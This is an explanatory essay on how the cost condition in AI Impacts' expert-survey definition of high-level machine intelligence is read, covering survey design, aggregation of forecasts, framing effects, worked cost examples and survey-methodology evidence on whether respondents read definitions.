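# How the words "better and more cheaply" are read in expert surveys on human-level AI

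## The AI Impacts surveys and their definition of human-level AI

The research project AI Impacts sent the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for human-level AI and defines it as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents estimate the probability of HLMI by various future years, and AI Impacts combines their answers into one forecast. The 2023 forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

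The words "and more cheaply" add a cost condition to the definition. An AI system that did every kind of work better than the people who now do it, but cost ten times their wages in chips and electricity, would not count as HLMI. The 2047 date is therefore a forecast about price as well as ability, and anyone who cites it as the year when machines will probably be able to do whatever people can do leaves out the price condition. How much this omission matters is harder to say, because it depends on whether the respondents thought about price when they answered and, if they did, whether it led them to give later dates.

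Summaries easily omit this cost clause, even in the papers that report the surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, and its abstract gives a 50% chance of AI "outperforming humans in all tasks in 45 years". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, published in October 2025, again summarises HLMI as machines outperforming humans in every possible task. Both papers print the full condition further down, but someone who read only the abstract would not learn of it. Nor would someone who read only VentureBeat's headline, which gave AI a 50% chance of beating humans at all tasks in 20 years. These summaries reach many people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in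 the world in 2017.

### Who answered

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has led all four surveys. The surveys go to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whatever their specialism. In 2016 the team contacted 1,634 people who had published the previous year at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (21%). The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, because the team was splitting its address list with another survey, and 738 replied (17%). For 2023 the team added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and contacted about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 replied (15%).

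In a 2023 pilot, the team offered $50 each to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey's response rate was 15%. AI Impacts compares this with an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate nearer 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have little reason to reply more often than others.

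The respondents' expertise matters more here than their number. They build AI systems, or at least publish research on them. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill, or expertise in the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. The price of a machine's work relative to a person's depends on both technical factors (how much computing a task takes) and non-technical ones (what chips, power and labour cost in a given year). The cost clause therefore requires respondents to forecast something partly outside their field.

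To keep the questionnaire short, the software randomly assigns each respondent one of several sets of questions. One set includes the question about HLMI, which covers tasks, and another includes a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers occupations. In 2023 the team analysed 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the two sets of answers is unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups of people.

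### Two definitions with a price in them

The HLMI definition has three sentences. The first compares unaided machines with human workers. The second instructs respondents to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. Courts require human jurors, so without this exclusion HLMI might never be reached, even if a machine could weigh evidence better than any juror. The third sentence, "Think feasibility, not adoption," does not mention price. It means that respondents should estimate when machines could do the work on the stated terms, even if employers, regulators or customers would take another twenty years to let them.

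Respondents must also assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their HLMI dates therefore should not allow for a war or a collapse of research funding that sets the field back by decades.

The definition contains no explanation of "unaided", but the word's natural meaning is "without human help", which rules out teams of people and machines. The machine would have to deliver a finished translation alone, so a translator who works three times as fast with AI drafts is not evidence of HLMI. Presumably the people who design the machine, repair it or supply its power do not count as help, since otherwise no machine could qualify. If a person has to check a machine's work, that person's wages should be counted in the machine's cost. An unaided machine has no such expense, so the comparison is between the cost of running the machine and the cost of employing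 the worker.

The survey defines FAOL in two steps. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do the whole job "better and more cheaply than human workers", with the same exclusion for jury members and the same feasibility instruction. Full automation of labor is reached when all occupations are fully automatable or, in the survey's restatement, when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", again "better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents therefore see the cost clause twice before giving a date for FAOL. They also answer more questions first. They give dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated and give a date for it, and only then give a date for all occupations.

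Grace and colleagues explain in the 2017 paper that they took the definition from an earlier survey and made it "more demanding" by requiring machines to be both better than people at all tasks and more cost-effective. They added that, all else being equal, surveys with a less demanding definition should produce earlier predicted dates.

A separate part of ESPAI asks about narrow tasks, 39 of them in 2023, and uses a different standard. The tasks include folding laundry, building a payment processing site from scratch and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a famous artist. Each respondent gets four tasks and estimates when each will be "feasible". A task counts as feasible once a leading, well-funded lab could build a system for it within a year, if the lab chose to. Respondents are told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This definition sets no limit on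 what the result may cost to run. A robot that folds shirts at a thousand dollars each would be too expensive for any shop, but if a leading lab could build it within a year, folding laundry would count as feasible.

The survey thus uses "feasible" in two senses. For the narrow tasks, it means that a top lab could do the task within a year. The HLMI and FAOL definitions don't include this lab criterion. They contrast feasibility with adoption, a sentence or two after requiring that machines do the work more cheaply than human workers. This makes it risky to compare the task dates directly with the HLMI date. HLMI is harder than folding laundry both because it covers every task and because it has to be cheap, and the two dates don't show how much each requirement contributes to the difference.

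Before sending out a survey, AI Impacts tests its wording by having trial respondents say aloud what they think each question means and how they are arriving at an answer. Such sessions are among the most direct ways to learn whether people notice the cost clause. The FAQ describes the procedure but includes no findings from it about price.

### From three guesses to one year

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for HLMI, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The team then fits a smooth curve to those three points, which implies a probability for every other year.

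The curve comes from the gamma family, a standard set of distributions for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers fix its form. The shape, k, governs how the climb begins, and the scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis. With k = 2, for instance, the chance that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ).

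For each respondent, the software looks for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three answers. In 2016 it used least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the answers. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't match three points exactly, so the fit loses a little of what the respondent said. The team then averages the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each future year. The published date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

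An example with two invented respondents shows how the averaging works. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. Ben gives it 10% within 19 years, 50% within 60 and 90% within 139. A gamma curve with k = 2 fits each set of answers to within about a percentage point, with θ close to 6 years for Ana and 36 for Ben. At 10 years, Ana's curve is at 50% and Ben's is at 3%, so the mean is about 27%. Just before year 22, Ana's is at 88% and Ben's is at 12%, so the mean is 50% and the survey would report "22 years". The average of the times at which they gave 50% is 35 years.

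If Ben doubles all his figures, his even chance comes after 120 years instead of 60, but the survey's midpoint moves only from 22 years to about 27. This matters for the cost clause. Suppose half the respondents consider price and name much later years because of it, while the other half don't consider it. The published date would shift by far less than the first half's answers did, and nobody could tell from the date alone that the two halves had answered different questions.

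The procedure also requires many smaller decisions. Some respondents say that HLMI will never arrive. In 2022 the team replaced "never" with the latest year any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. It also discarded answers with a missing number and answers in which the probability that HLMI had arrived fell over time, which is impossible. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes more generally that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

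Whether the survey fixes the probabilities or the years has a large effect on the answers. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and fill in the number of years. The other half get fixed years, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years from now, and fill in the probabilities. (Most other milestones use 50 years as the last point. The 40 entered the HLMI question by mistake in an earlier survey, and the team has kept it so that the results stay comparable.) The choice should make no difference, because either way a respondent is marking three points on what ought to be the same curve.

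In the 2023 survey, respondents given fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040), while those given fixed years reached it after 34 (2057). Fixed years had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Psychologists call this a framing effect, because the way of asking changes the answers although the thing asked about stays the same. Grace, Stewart and colleagues say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, that they do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the familiar date of 2047.

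That 17-year difference came from a change that left the definition of HLMI the same. Removing "and more cheaply" would change the definition, but it could easily shift the forecast dates by less than that. Its effect would therefore be hard to detect by comparing one survey with another, since other changes can shift the dates by as much as 17 years.

### The dates so far

For each of the three surveys, the table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance, as reported in the 2025 journal paper.

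| Survey | Respondents | HLMI: every task | FAOL: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT was launched. The change of venues probably does not explain this shift, since the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences held much the same opinions as the full sample. The FAOL date moved later and then earlier, and in every survey it is more than sixty years after the HLMI date, although both have the same price condition.

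Published figures differ slightly for two of these entries. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave that year's HLMI date as 2059. It became 2060 after small changes to the code and better data cleaning, according to a footnote in the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues. The 2017 paper put FAOL 122 years away. Counting from 2016, that is 2138, two years later than the figure in the table. These differences are trivial compared with the framing effect.

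The gap between the two milestones also depends on the probability chosen. The 2023 forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% level. Individual respondents' answers vary widely around all of these figures. The confidence band around the 2023 paper's forecast is narrow because of the sample size, not because the researchers agree with one another.

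AI Impacts has released the results of its 2024 survey, which its FAQ still listed as coming "soon" at the end of October 2025. The announcement on its website is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. AI Impacts describes the survey there as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right, because the previous year's survey had 2,778 respondents. The announcement gives no year for HLMI or FAOL and does not include the questions. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from one survey to the next, so the cost clause was very probably in the 2024 questionnaire as well. "Sooner" suggests that at least some dates have moved earlier again, but the title does not specify which milestones moved, or by how much.

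## First reading: cost is a full part of the definition

On the most literal reading, a machine must do the task both better and more cheaply than people to count as HLMI, so one that is better but more expensive falls short. There is good evidence that the people who wrote the definition meant it this way.

In the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues introduce the definition by saying that the milestone matters because AI would have "profound social consequences" if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively. The cost clause connects the milestone to those consequences. If a flawless robot surgeon cost ten times a surgeon's salary, a hospital would probably keep employing surgeons, so readers could learn little about surgeons' jobs from a forecast of flawless robot surgery that left out the price.

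The clause was also a deliberate addition. The definition that Grace and colleagues adapted, from Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), required a machine to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person and did not mention price. Katja Grace's short blog post *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) had already distinguished a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost from one that does so at the price of a human. Grace argued that the first could plausibly come years before the second and would arguably be much less exciting economically, but that people often imagine the two arriving together because they have no separate concepts for them. The first survey went out fifteen months after the post, with "and more cheaply" in its definition.

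*Human-Level AI* (2014, last updated 2022), a reference page by AI Impacts, lists questions that anyone using the term has to settle, including whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level or whether it needs to be "human-priced". AI Impacts thinks both meanings are useful for different purposes. The human-cost meaning is the relevant one for AI replacing workers, very fast economic growth and legitimate AI development that speeds itself up. The any-cost meaning matters for how people will respond to human-level AI, and for whether such an AI might acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction.

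Most of ESPAI's later questions about HLMI fit the human-cost meaning. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeats the whole definition, including the cost clause, before asking how likely it is that global technological progress will speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two or thirty years of HLMI. Machine researchers that cost ten billion dollars a year each could hardly cause such a speedup. The next question is about machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", which is defined in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". The survey's designers evidently thought of cheapness as one way of being better.

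The cost clause fits less well with the question about HLMI's long-run impact on humanity, where the possible answers range from rapid human flourishing to extinction. The 2022 questionnaire repeats the clause there, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that the 2016 survey did too. But AI Impacts itself says the any-cost meaning is the one that matters for destructive AI, and a dangerous AI could exist while still far too expensive to count as HLMI. Treating the HLMI date as the start of the danger may therefore put that start too late.

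### Two conditions on every task

The literal reading has a simple logical structure. For each task i, let aᵢ be the year in which machines can first do the task better than people, and cᵢ the year in which a machine that good can first do it for less than people cost. The two years may coincide, but cᵢ can't come before aᵢ. HLMI arrives when the last task meets its later condition:

HLMI date = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) ≥ max(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = ability-only date.

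As an example with invented dates, suppose there were only three tasks. Machines translate contracts both better and more cheaply than people from 2027. They become better than surgeons in 2042 and, because surgeons are expensive, cheaper in the same year. They become better than electricians in 2036 but not cheaper until 2046. The ability-only milestone then falls in 2042, when machines are better at all three tasks, and HLMI falls in 2046, when they are also cheaper at all three.

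If the robot electrician became cheap in 2041 instead, its price would still have delayed that one job by five years, but HLMI would come in 2042, the same year as the ability-only milestone. Cost delays HLMI only if some task is still too expensive after machines have mastered every task. Cost is then a binding condition, meaning that it changes the date because it is met later than the others. A respondent can therefore take the cost clause fully into account and still give the same date as without it.

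The same structure limits the probabilities. For any year t,

P(HLMI by t) = P(ability by t) × P(cheap enough by t, given ability by t).

The second factor is at most 1, so HLMI cannot be more probable by a given year than the ability-only milestone. A respondent who gives ability a 50% chance by 2040, and thinks the cost condition would be met in 80% of those cases, should give HLMI a 40% chance by then. The survey averages respondents' probabilities, so the same limit applies to the published forecast. If every respondent read the definition literally and answered consistently, their combined 50% date for ability alone would be 2047 or earlier.

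This reading assumes that a single machine must meet both conditions for a given task. The wording supports this, since "better and more cheaply" describes one way of accomplishing the task. A free app that produces rough translations and a very expensive system that produces excellent ones do not together translate better and more cheaply than a person. Different machines may do different tasks, however, because the definition refers to "machines" in the plural. A large collection of specialised devices could therefore qualify.

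Requiring both conditions also makes the definition stricter than the clause's purpose calls for. AI Impacts imagines an AI whose haircuts are slightly worse than a hairdresser's but so cheap that it replaces every hairdresser. Under the ESPAI definition, HLMI would not be reached for as long as those haircuts stayed worse. Customers trade quality against price, but the definition makes no allowance for this, so some of the social consequences could arrive well before the milestone.

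### What the machine costs

The definition does not specify which of a machine's costs count. The narrowest reading includes only running costs: electricity, computing time and repairs. A broader one adds a share of the development cost. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, points out in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026) that a company pays once to train a model and can spread the expense over all its users, whereas every human worker has to learn the job afresh. The share per task therefore depends on how many tasks the model does. A billion dollars of training adds one dollar to the cost of each task if the model does a billion tasks, and a thousand dollars if it does a million. This matters because the definition covers every task, including rare ones. A machine that needed special development to restore church organs might never restore enough of them to recover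 that expense.

The same AI model can be cheaper than a person on short tasks and more expensive on longer ones of the same kind. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared AI agents with software engineers costing $120 an hour. He calculated each agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. Ord suspected that the price data for OpenAI's models were somewhat too high, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5. He also notes that an agent working at the limit of its ability fails half the time. If the failures are easy to spot and the agent tries again, each success costs on average twice as much as a single attempt.

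The comparison also has to be per task. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already 'far beyond...'* quotes Nvidia's Bryan Catanzaro as saying that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. As the article notes, it is unclear whether he meant the total or the cost per worker. A team can spend more on computing than on salaries even if machines do each task more cheaply than people would.

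Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the HLMI definition as "seemingly including robotics", and "every task" appears to cover manual work. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Grace originally intended "task" to be general enough that a whole occupation could count as one complicated task. If so, a surgeon's job is a task, and the cost of having a machine do it presumably includes the robotic arms and instruments as well as the software.

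The hourly cost of equipment depends on how long it lasts and how much it is used. AI Impacts assumes a human wage of very roughly $100 an hour and calculates that someone could spend $2.6 million on computing hardware that lasts three years and still pay no more per hour than for a person. That figure is correct only if the hardware runs day and night. If it ran 2,000 hours a year, about as long as a full-time employee works, the limit would be $600,000.

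"More cheaply" could also refer to either what the customer pays or what the work costs the supplier. Patel estimates that the AI company Anthropic had a 40% margin in 2025 and probably more than 80% on running its Fable model in 2026. At an 80% margin, a job that costs the supplier $10 sells for $50. If a person would do the same job for $30, the machine is cheaper by the supplier's cost but more expensive by the customer's price.

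The difference could widen as machines improve. Patel reckons that if one leading AI chip could do a software engineer's work, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current rate, because that is what the work is worth. Sellers of machine labour would then have little reason to charge much less than a human wage, however little the chips cost to make, so at market prices the machine might be barely cheaper than the engineer, or no cheaper. The supplier's cost is probably closer to what the definition means by feasibility, but that cost can also rise, because an AI company that rents its chips has to pay the higher rent.

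### Which workers, and when

The human side of the comparison is equally vague. "Human workers" could mean the average person in the job, the best, or the cheapest who can do it properly. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* notes that hardware costing $1,000 an hour would begin to compete with some very expensive people. At that price, almost everyone else would still be cheaper than the machine. If machines have to undercut every competent worker, the benchmark for translation is the cheapest competent translator anywhere in the world, while for plumbing it is the cheapest competent plumber who can get to the house.

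The cost comparison also depends on which year's wages are used. The questions about particular jobs refer to "present-day occupations", but respondents aren't told to use present-day wages. Wages at the time of HLMI seem the more natural benchmark, and AI might change those wages. Workers undercut by a machine may accept lower pay, possibly low enough that the machine is no longer cheaper. HLMI could then arrive one year and lapse the next, although the survey's curves can't show this because they only rise. Pay could also rise in the jobs that machines still can't do, which would make those jobs easier to undercut once machines could do them.

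### Pricing machines that nobody has made

The feasibility instruction also makes cost harder to judge, because respondents should ignore adoption, but adoption affects cost. Factories make things cheaply when they make a lot of them, which they do when customers buy. A hand-built laboratory robot may cost many times more than the same robot from a production line, and nobody may have a reason to build that line until there are enough customers.

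The FAOL definition explicitly concerns machines that "could be built" to do the work more cheaply, so respondents have to estimate the cost of machines that may never go into production. The HLMI question in the 2022 questionnaire instead asks for the probability of "HLMI existing", which sounds more like a question about real machines with real costs. On its human-level AI page, AI Impacts asks whether the AI must have been built at all, and whether it must be available in a particular quantity or price range. The ESPAI definition does not settle either point.

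The most consistent interpretation is probably that respondents should imagine a company setting out to supply as many machines as the work requires, using that year's technology, and estimate what each task would then cost. This keeps price in the definition but leaves out the customer's decision to buy. The interpretation works well for software because another copy of a program costs almost nothing.

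It works less well for anything that depends on a scarce input. Patel argues that AI companies' supply of computing power, which grows about threefold a year, may not keep up with how useful it is becoming, and that its price will rise as a result. There might be enough chips for machines to do any one task more cheaply than people, but far too few to do all tasks at once at that price, and "every task" could mean either.

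### The cost of wiring a house

Wiring a new home shows how much these choices matter. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that within 17 years a leading lab could build a machine to install the electrical wiring in a new home. The question set no limit on price. Suppose such a robot exists and does better work than any electrician. The figures that follow are invented.

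An electrician takes 60 hours to wire a house and costs the employer $50 an hour, or $3,000 per house. The robot uses $1,000 of power, computing and repairs per house, and wires 300 houses before it wears out. Building one robot by hand costs $750,000, or $2,500 per house. If a factory made 10,000 of them, each would cost $150,000, or $500 per house. Development cost $3 billion, which comes to $1,000 per house if 10,000 robots wire 300 houses each.

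| What counts as cost | Running | Robot | Development | Total per house | Below $3,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost only | $1,000 | – | – | $1,000 | Yes |
| Running cost plus a hand-built robot | $1,000 | $2,500 | – | $3,500 | No |
| All costs, with 10,000 robots made | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $2,500 | Yes |

The verdict changes from yes to no and back to yes, although the robot's abilities stay the same. The last total includes the most kinds of cost but is lower than the second because it assumes mass production. If the company made only 20 robots by hand, the development cost alone would be $500,000 per house.

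The result also depends on the wage. Where electricians cost $10 an hour, the human price is $600 and the robot fails on all three counts. If competition from robots pushed the $50 wage down to $40, the electrician would cost $2,400 and the mass-produced robot would no longer be cheaper. A surgical robot might pass more easily. Even a hand-built wiring robot costs only about $58 for each hour of human work it replaces, and a surgical robot with the same hourly cost would be much cheaper than a surgeon who cost $300 an hour.

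### Can respondents apply so loose a condition?

Thousands of researchers can't all have resolved these ambiguities in the same way. AI Impacts told respondents in 2022 that the whole survey would take about 15 minutes, which is too little time to work out the depreciation on a robot. Even if everyone noticed the cost clause, one person might have thought of electricity bills and another of the full price of a robot, in which case the published date would combine answers to different questions.

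Someone forecasting decades ahead doesn't need that much precision, though. They may only need to ask whether a machine's work would cost far more than a wage, far less, or about the same. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* estimates that the price of computing fell about tenfold every four years over a quarter of a century. If the cost of machine work fell at that rate, two respondents whose accounting differed by a factor of three would disagree by only about two years on when machines became cheaper. The framing effect in the 2023 survey was much larger, at 17 years.

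Uncertainty about the technology can also be much larger than any ambiguity in the wording. The same page estimates that computing power equal to a human brain's costs between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour. The range is so wide mainly because estimates of the brain's computing power differ so much. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the survey's forecasts as rough estimates.

This defence of the clause is weaker for physical work than for software, and weaker for the survey's early dates than for its later ones. Motors and gearboxes are unlikely to get cheaper as fast as chips have, so a threefold disagreement about the cost of physical work could mean a much longer disagreement about time. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, only four years ahead, and a two-year ambiguity is half of that period.

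## Second reading: respondents answer about ability alone

Whatever the definition says, many respondents may have taken HLMI to mean machines that are better than people at everything, and estimated when such machines would exist without considering what they would cost. The published date would then be mostly a forecast of ability. This reading is about how respondents answered the questionnaire, so a closer study of the definition can't settle whether it is right, and there is little direct evidence.

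A respondent might answer about ability alone after skimming the definition and missing the words "and more cheaply". Another might read those words but soon forget them, because the answer boxes refer only to the probability of "HLMI existing". A respondent who remembers the words and concludes that price won't cause any delay would give the same date, but would have answered the question as written.

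A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people who consider price give HLMI 80% of the probability they would give to ability alone. Suppose also that half the respondents consider price, half don't, and the two halves otherwise agree. If A is the probability they would all give to ability by 2047, the survey's average for that year is

½ · A + ½ · 0.8A = 0.9A.

The survey's average for 2047 was 50%, so A would be about 56% and the chance of HLMI as defined would be about 44%. If nobody considered price, A would be 50% and the chance of HLMI would be 40%. In either case, HLMI would reach a 50% chance somewhat later than 2047.

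### How closely do researchers read the questions?

Jeffrey Heninger, who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys but was not deeply involved in either, doubts that most respondents read the wording closely. In a LessWrong post on HLMI and FAOL, Heninger looks for reasons why the two forecasts are so far apart. One possible reason is that only the HLMI question is preceded by an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, but Heninger thinks most respondents didn't read the questions closely enough for this to explain the gap. Heninger also considers adding a fuller explanation of "task" to the definition, but predicts that most people wouldn't read it carefully.

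Neither remark is about price, so extending them to the cost clause is an inference, and there are reasons to extend them only partly. The instruction about disruption sets a background condition, and a respondent can skip it and still know what HLMI is. But the cost clause is in the middle of the sentence that defines HLMI, so a respondent has to read past it to find out what the machines are compared with. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* also shows that the whole definition was only 43 words long, and that the HLMI question came straight after the consent page, when respondents were presumably freshest. The questionnaire repeats the definition on two later pages, but by then respondents had already given their dates.

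Some of the 2023 answers show clear signs of haste or confusion. Grace and colleagues checked 2,752 people's answers about milestones and found that 206 people (about 7%) gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as time passed. Others typed a calendar year, such as 2033, when the question asked for a number of years. On a question about what drives AI progress, so many people answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected they had misunderstood it. The 2016 version of that question, at least, included a worked example of how to enter an answer.

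These slips are weak evidence of how many people overlooked the price. Software can detect a falling probability, but an answer about ability alone looks the same as an answer about HLMI. Elsewhere in the 2023 survey, no more than 22 of roughly 1,345 people chose "I don't understand" for any one scenario, but people who overlook a condition believe they have understood, so they wouldn't choose that option. Still, more than nine in ten respondents never gave falling probabilities, which suggests that most were making a reasonable effort.

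### When the survey added words to other questions

The best test would be to give a random half of the respondents the HLMI definition without "and more cheaply" and compare the dates they predict with the other half's. AI Impacts has run similar tests on other questions, and the results suggest that respondents don't always treat an added phrase as logic requires.

In 2023, each respondent received one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The broadest question was how likely future AI advances were to cause such an outcome. One narrower version covered only outcomes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the other covered only outcomes within the next 100 years. Both narrower events are part of the broad one, so neither can be more probable than it.

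| Version of the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Only through inability to control AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Only within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The time limit lowered the mean slightly, as a restriction should. The condition about control raised both the mean and the median, according to the figures in Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint. Respondents must have noticed the condition for it to have this effect, but they probably didn't treat it as a restriction. It may have made them think of a vivid way for things to go wrong.

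The team also defined "AI safety research" for everyone who answered a question about its priority, and gave half of them an extra example, research on biases in AI models. The difference between the two groups' answers was not statistically significant. Either respondents took little notice of the list of examples or the extra example didn't change their opinion of the field.

These results weaken the assumption that adding a cost condition must have pushed HLMI dates later. A respondent could read "more cheaply", think of software that costs almost nothing to copy, and give an earlier date as a result. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the extinction questions have no separate definition to remember, and people may answer them from general mood.

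### Experiments on definitions in web surveys

Survey researchers have studied whether people use the definitions they are offered. *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys* (Conrad, Couper and colleagues, 2006) starts from earlier laboratory studies in which participants answered questions about fictional people. The questions used everyday words, such as "job" and "furniture", that were ambiguous in the case described, so a definition would have helped.

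In one computer-based study, researchers warned some participants that everyday words might have a special meaning in the survey, and these participants clicked for a definition 83% of the time when a word was ambiguous. Participants who were told only that definitions were available did so 23% of the time. In a similar telephone study, people who had received the warning asked the interviewer for a definition in 47% of such cases. Clicking was equally easy for both computer groups, so the warning caused the difference between them. People look up a word when they suspect they might misunderstand it.

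Misunderstandings of this kind can greatly change a survey's results. In a telephone study that Conrad and Schober published in 2000, 95% of responses were consistent with the official definitions when interviewers could clarify what a question meant, compared with 57% when interviewers had to stick to the script.

For the 2006 paper, Conrad and colleagues moved the question out of the laboratory. They put definitions into an online lifestyle questionnaire that 2,871 members of two commercial survey panels completed. One page asked how much of four foods or nutrients people consumed, from "much less than I should" to "much more than I should". Respondents could look up each item, and the researchers randomly varied three features:

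- the effort required, which was one click, two clicks, or a click followed by scrolling through a glossary;
- the items, which were either everyday words such as "vegetables" or technical terms such as "polyunsaturated fatty acid";
- the content of the definitions, which either contained a surprise (French fries and potato chips count as vegetables) or told people roughly what they already knew.

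Respondents rarely asked for definitions. They asked more often when the term was technical or when one click was enough, and those who found their first definition useful went on to look up more. In a second experiment, people used definitions substantially more often when they only had to move the mouse over a word, so even having to click apparently deterred some respondents.

The researchers suggest that most people see their task as answering the question, which they can do without checking what it means. People also assume that the question was written in words they would understand. A US labour survey asks how many hours a week people "usually" work. Hardly anyone would think to look up the survey's definition of "usually", which is half the time or more, or the most frequent schedule of the past four or five months.

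ESPAI shows the HLMI definition to everyone without a click, so the low lookup rates in these experiments don't carry over to it. *Increasing respondents' use of definitions in web surveys* (Peytchev, Conrad and colleagues, 2010) is a closer match. It compared definitions printed next to the question with definitions that appeared when the mouse moved over a term, and found that people consulted the printed ones more. A definition's length made no difference to how often people used it, so respondents may skip the short HLMI definition more often than one would expect.

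Respondents may misunderstand a definition even when it is always visible. Conrad, Schober and Coiner (2007) argue that web surveys are usually designed as though presenting a question were the same as having it understood. A researcher unsure whether an expensive machine counts could ask in conversation, but on the ESPAI page they have to decide alone, and no question checks their decision. Methodologists are still looking for remedies. In *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification* (2025), Spiegelman and Conrad explore whether it helps to read definitions aloud as well as show them as text.

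The two groups of respondents are also very different. Only 31% of the 2006 panel had a college degree, and panelists received a ticket in a prize draw. The 2023 ESPAI respondents had all published AI research, where missing a condition can ruin a proof or an experiment. They received $50 for a survey that took an estimated 16 minutes, or nearly $190 an hour. That is enough to make some people feel obliged to answer carefully, but respondents were paid for taking the survey, whether or not they read it closely.

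Expertise could also make respondents read less carefully. "High-level machine intelligence" is not an everyday phrase, which should encourage people to look at the definition, as the technical food terms did. But many AI researchers already have their own idea of human-level AI, and those who recognise the subject may feel as little need to study the definition as most people do with "vegetables". The experiments make it likely that some ESPAI respondents overlooked the cost clause, but they don't show whether it was a tenth of them or most of them.

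### Think-aloud tests and comment boxes

AI Impacts can reasonably answer doubts about whether people understand its questions, because it listened to trial respondents think aloud about them and refined the wording in response. If these respondents had regularly ignored price, the team would have had a good opportunity to notice.

However, very little from these sessions has been published. The 2025 journal paper mentions interviews with AI researchers and students, but describes them as a test of the new questions written for 2023. The HLMI question dates from 2016, so it was not one of these. The 2024 preprint has one remark about what the team learned. Citing their "experience with question testing", Grace and colleagues suggest that people may include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. They add that people might take FAOL to require the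 adoption of AI, "contrary to the question wording". The remark doesn't mention price, and it doesn't appear in the journal version.

That second suggestion is still relevant here. The preprint prints the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" in italics, soon after the cost clause. If respondents can miss that, they can also miss three unemphasised words in a longer sentence. But missing the instruction could also have the opposite effect, because a respondent who wrongly imagines employers deciding whether to buy machines will probably think about what the machines cost, even without having noticed the cost clause.

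Think-aloud sessions are also limited because they can show only whether people understand the definition when they attend to it, not whether they usually do attend to it. Asking someone to describe what a question means warns them that the meaning might not be obvious. Test respondents are therefore much like the laboratory participants who looked up 83% of the ambiguous words, while someone who takes the survey alone between meetings is more like those who looked up 23%.

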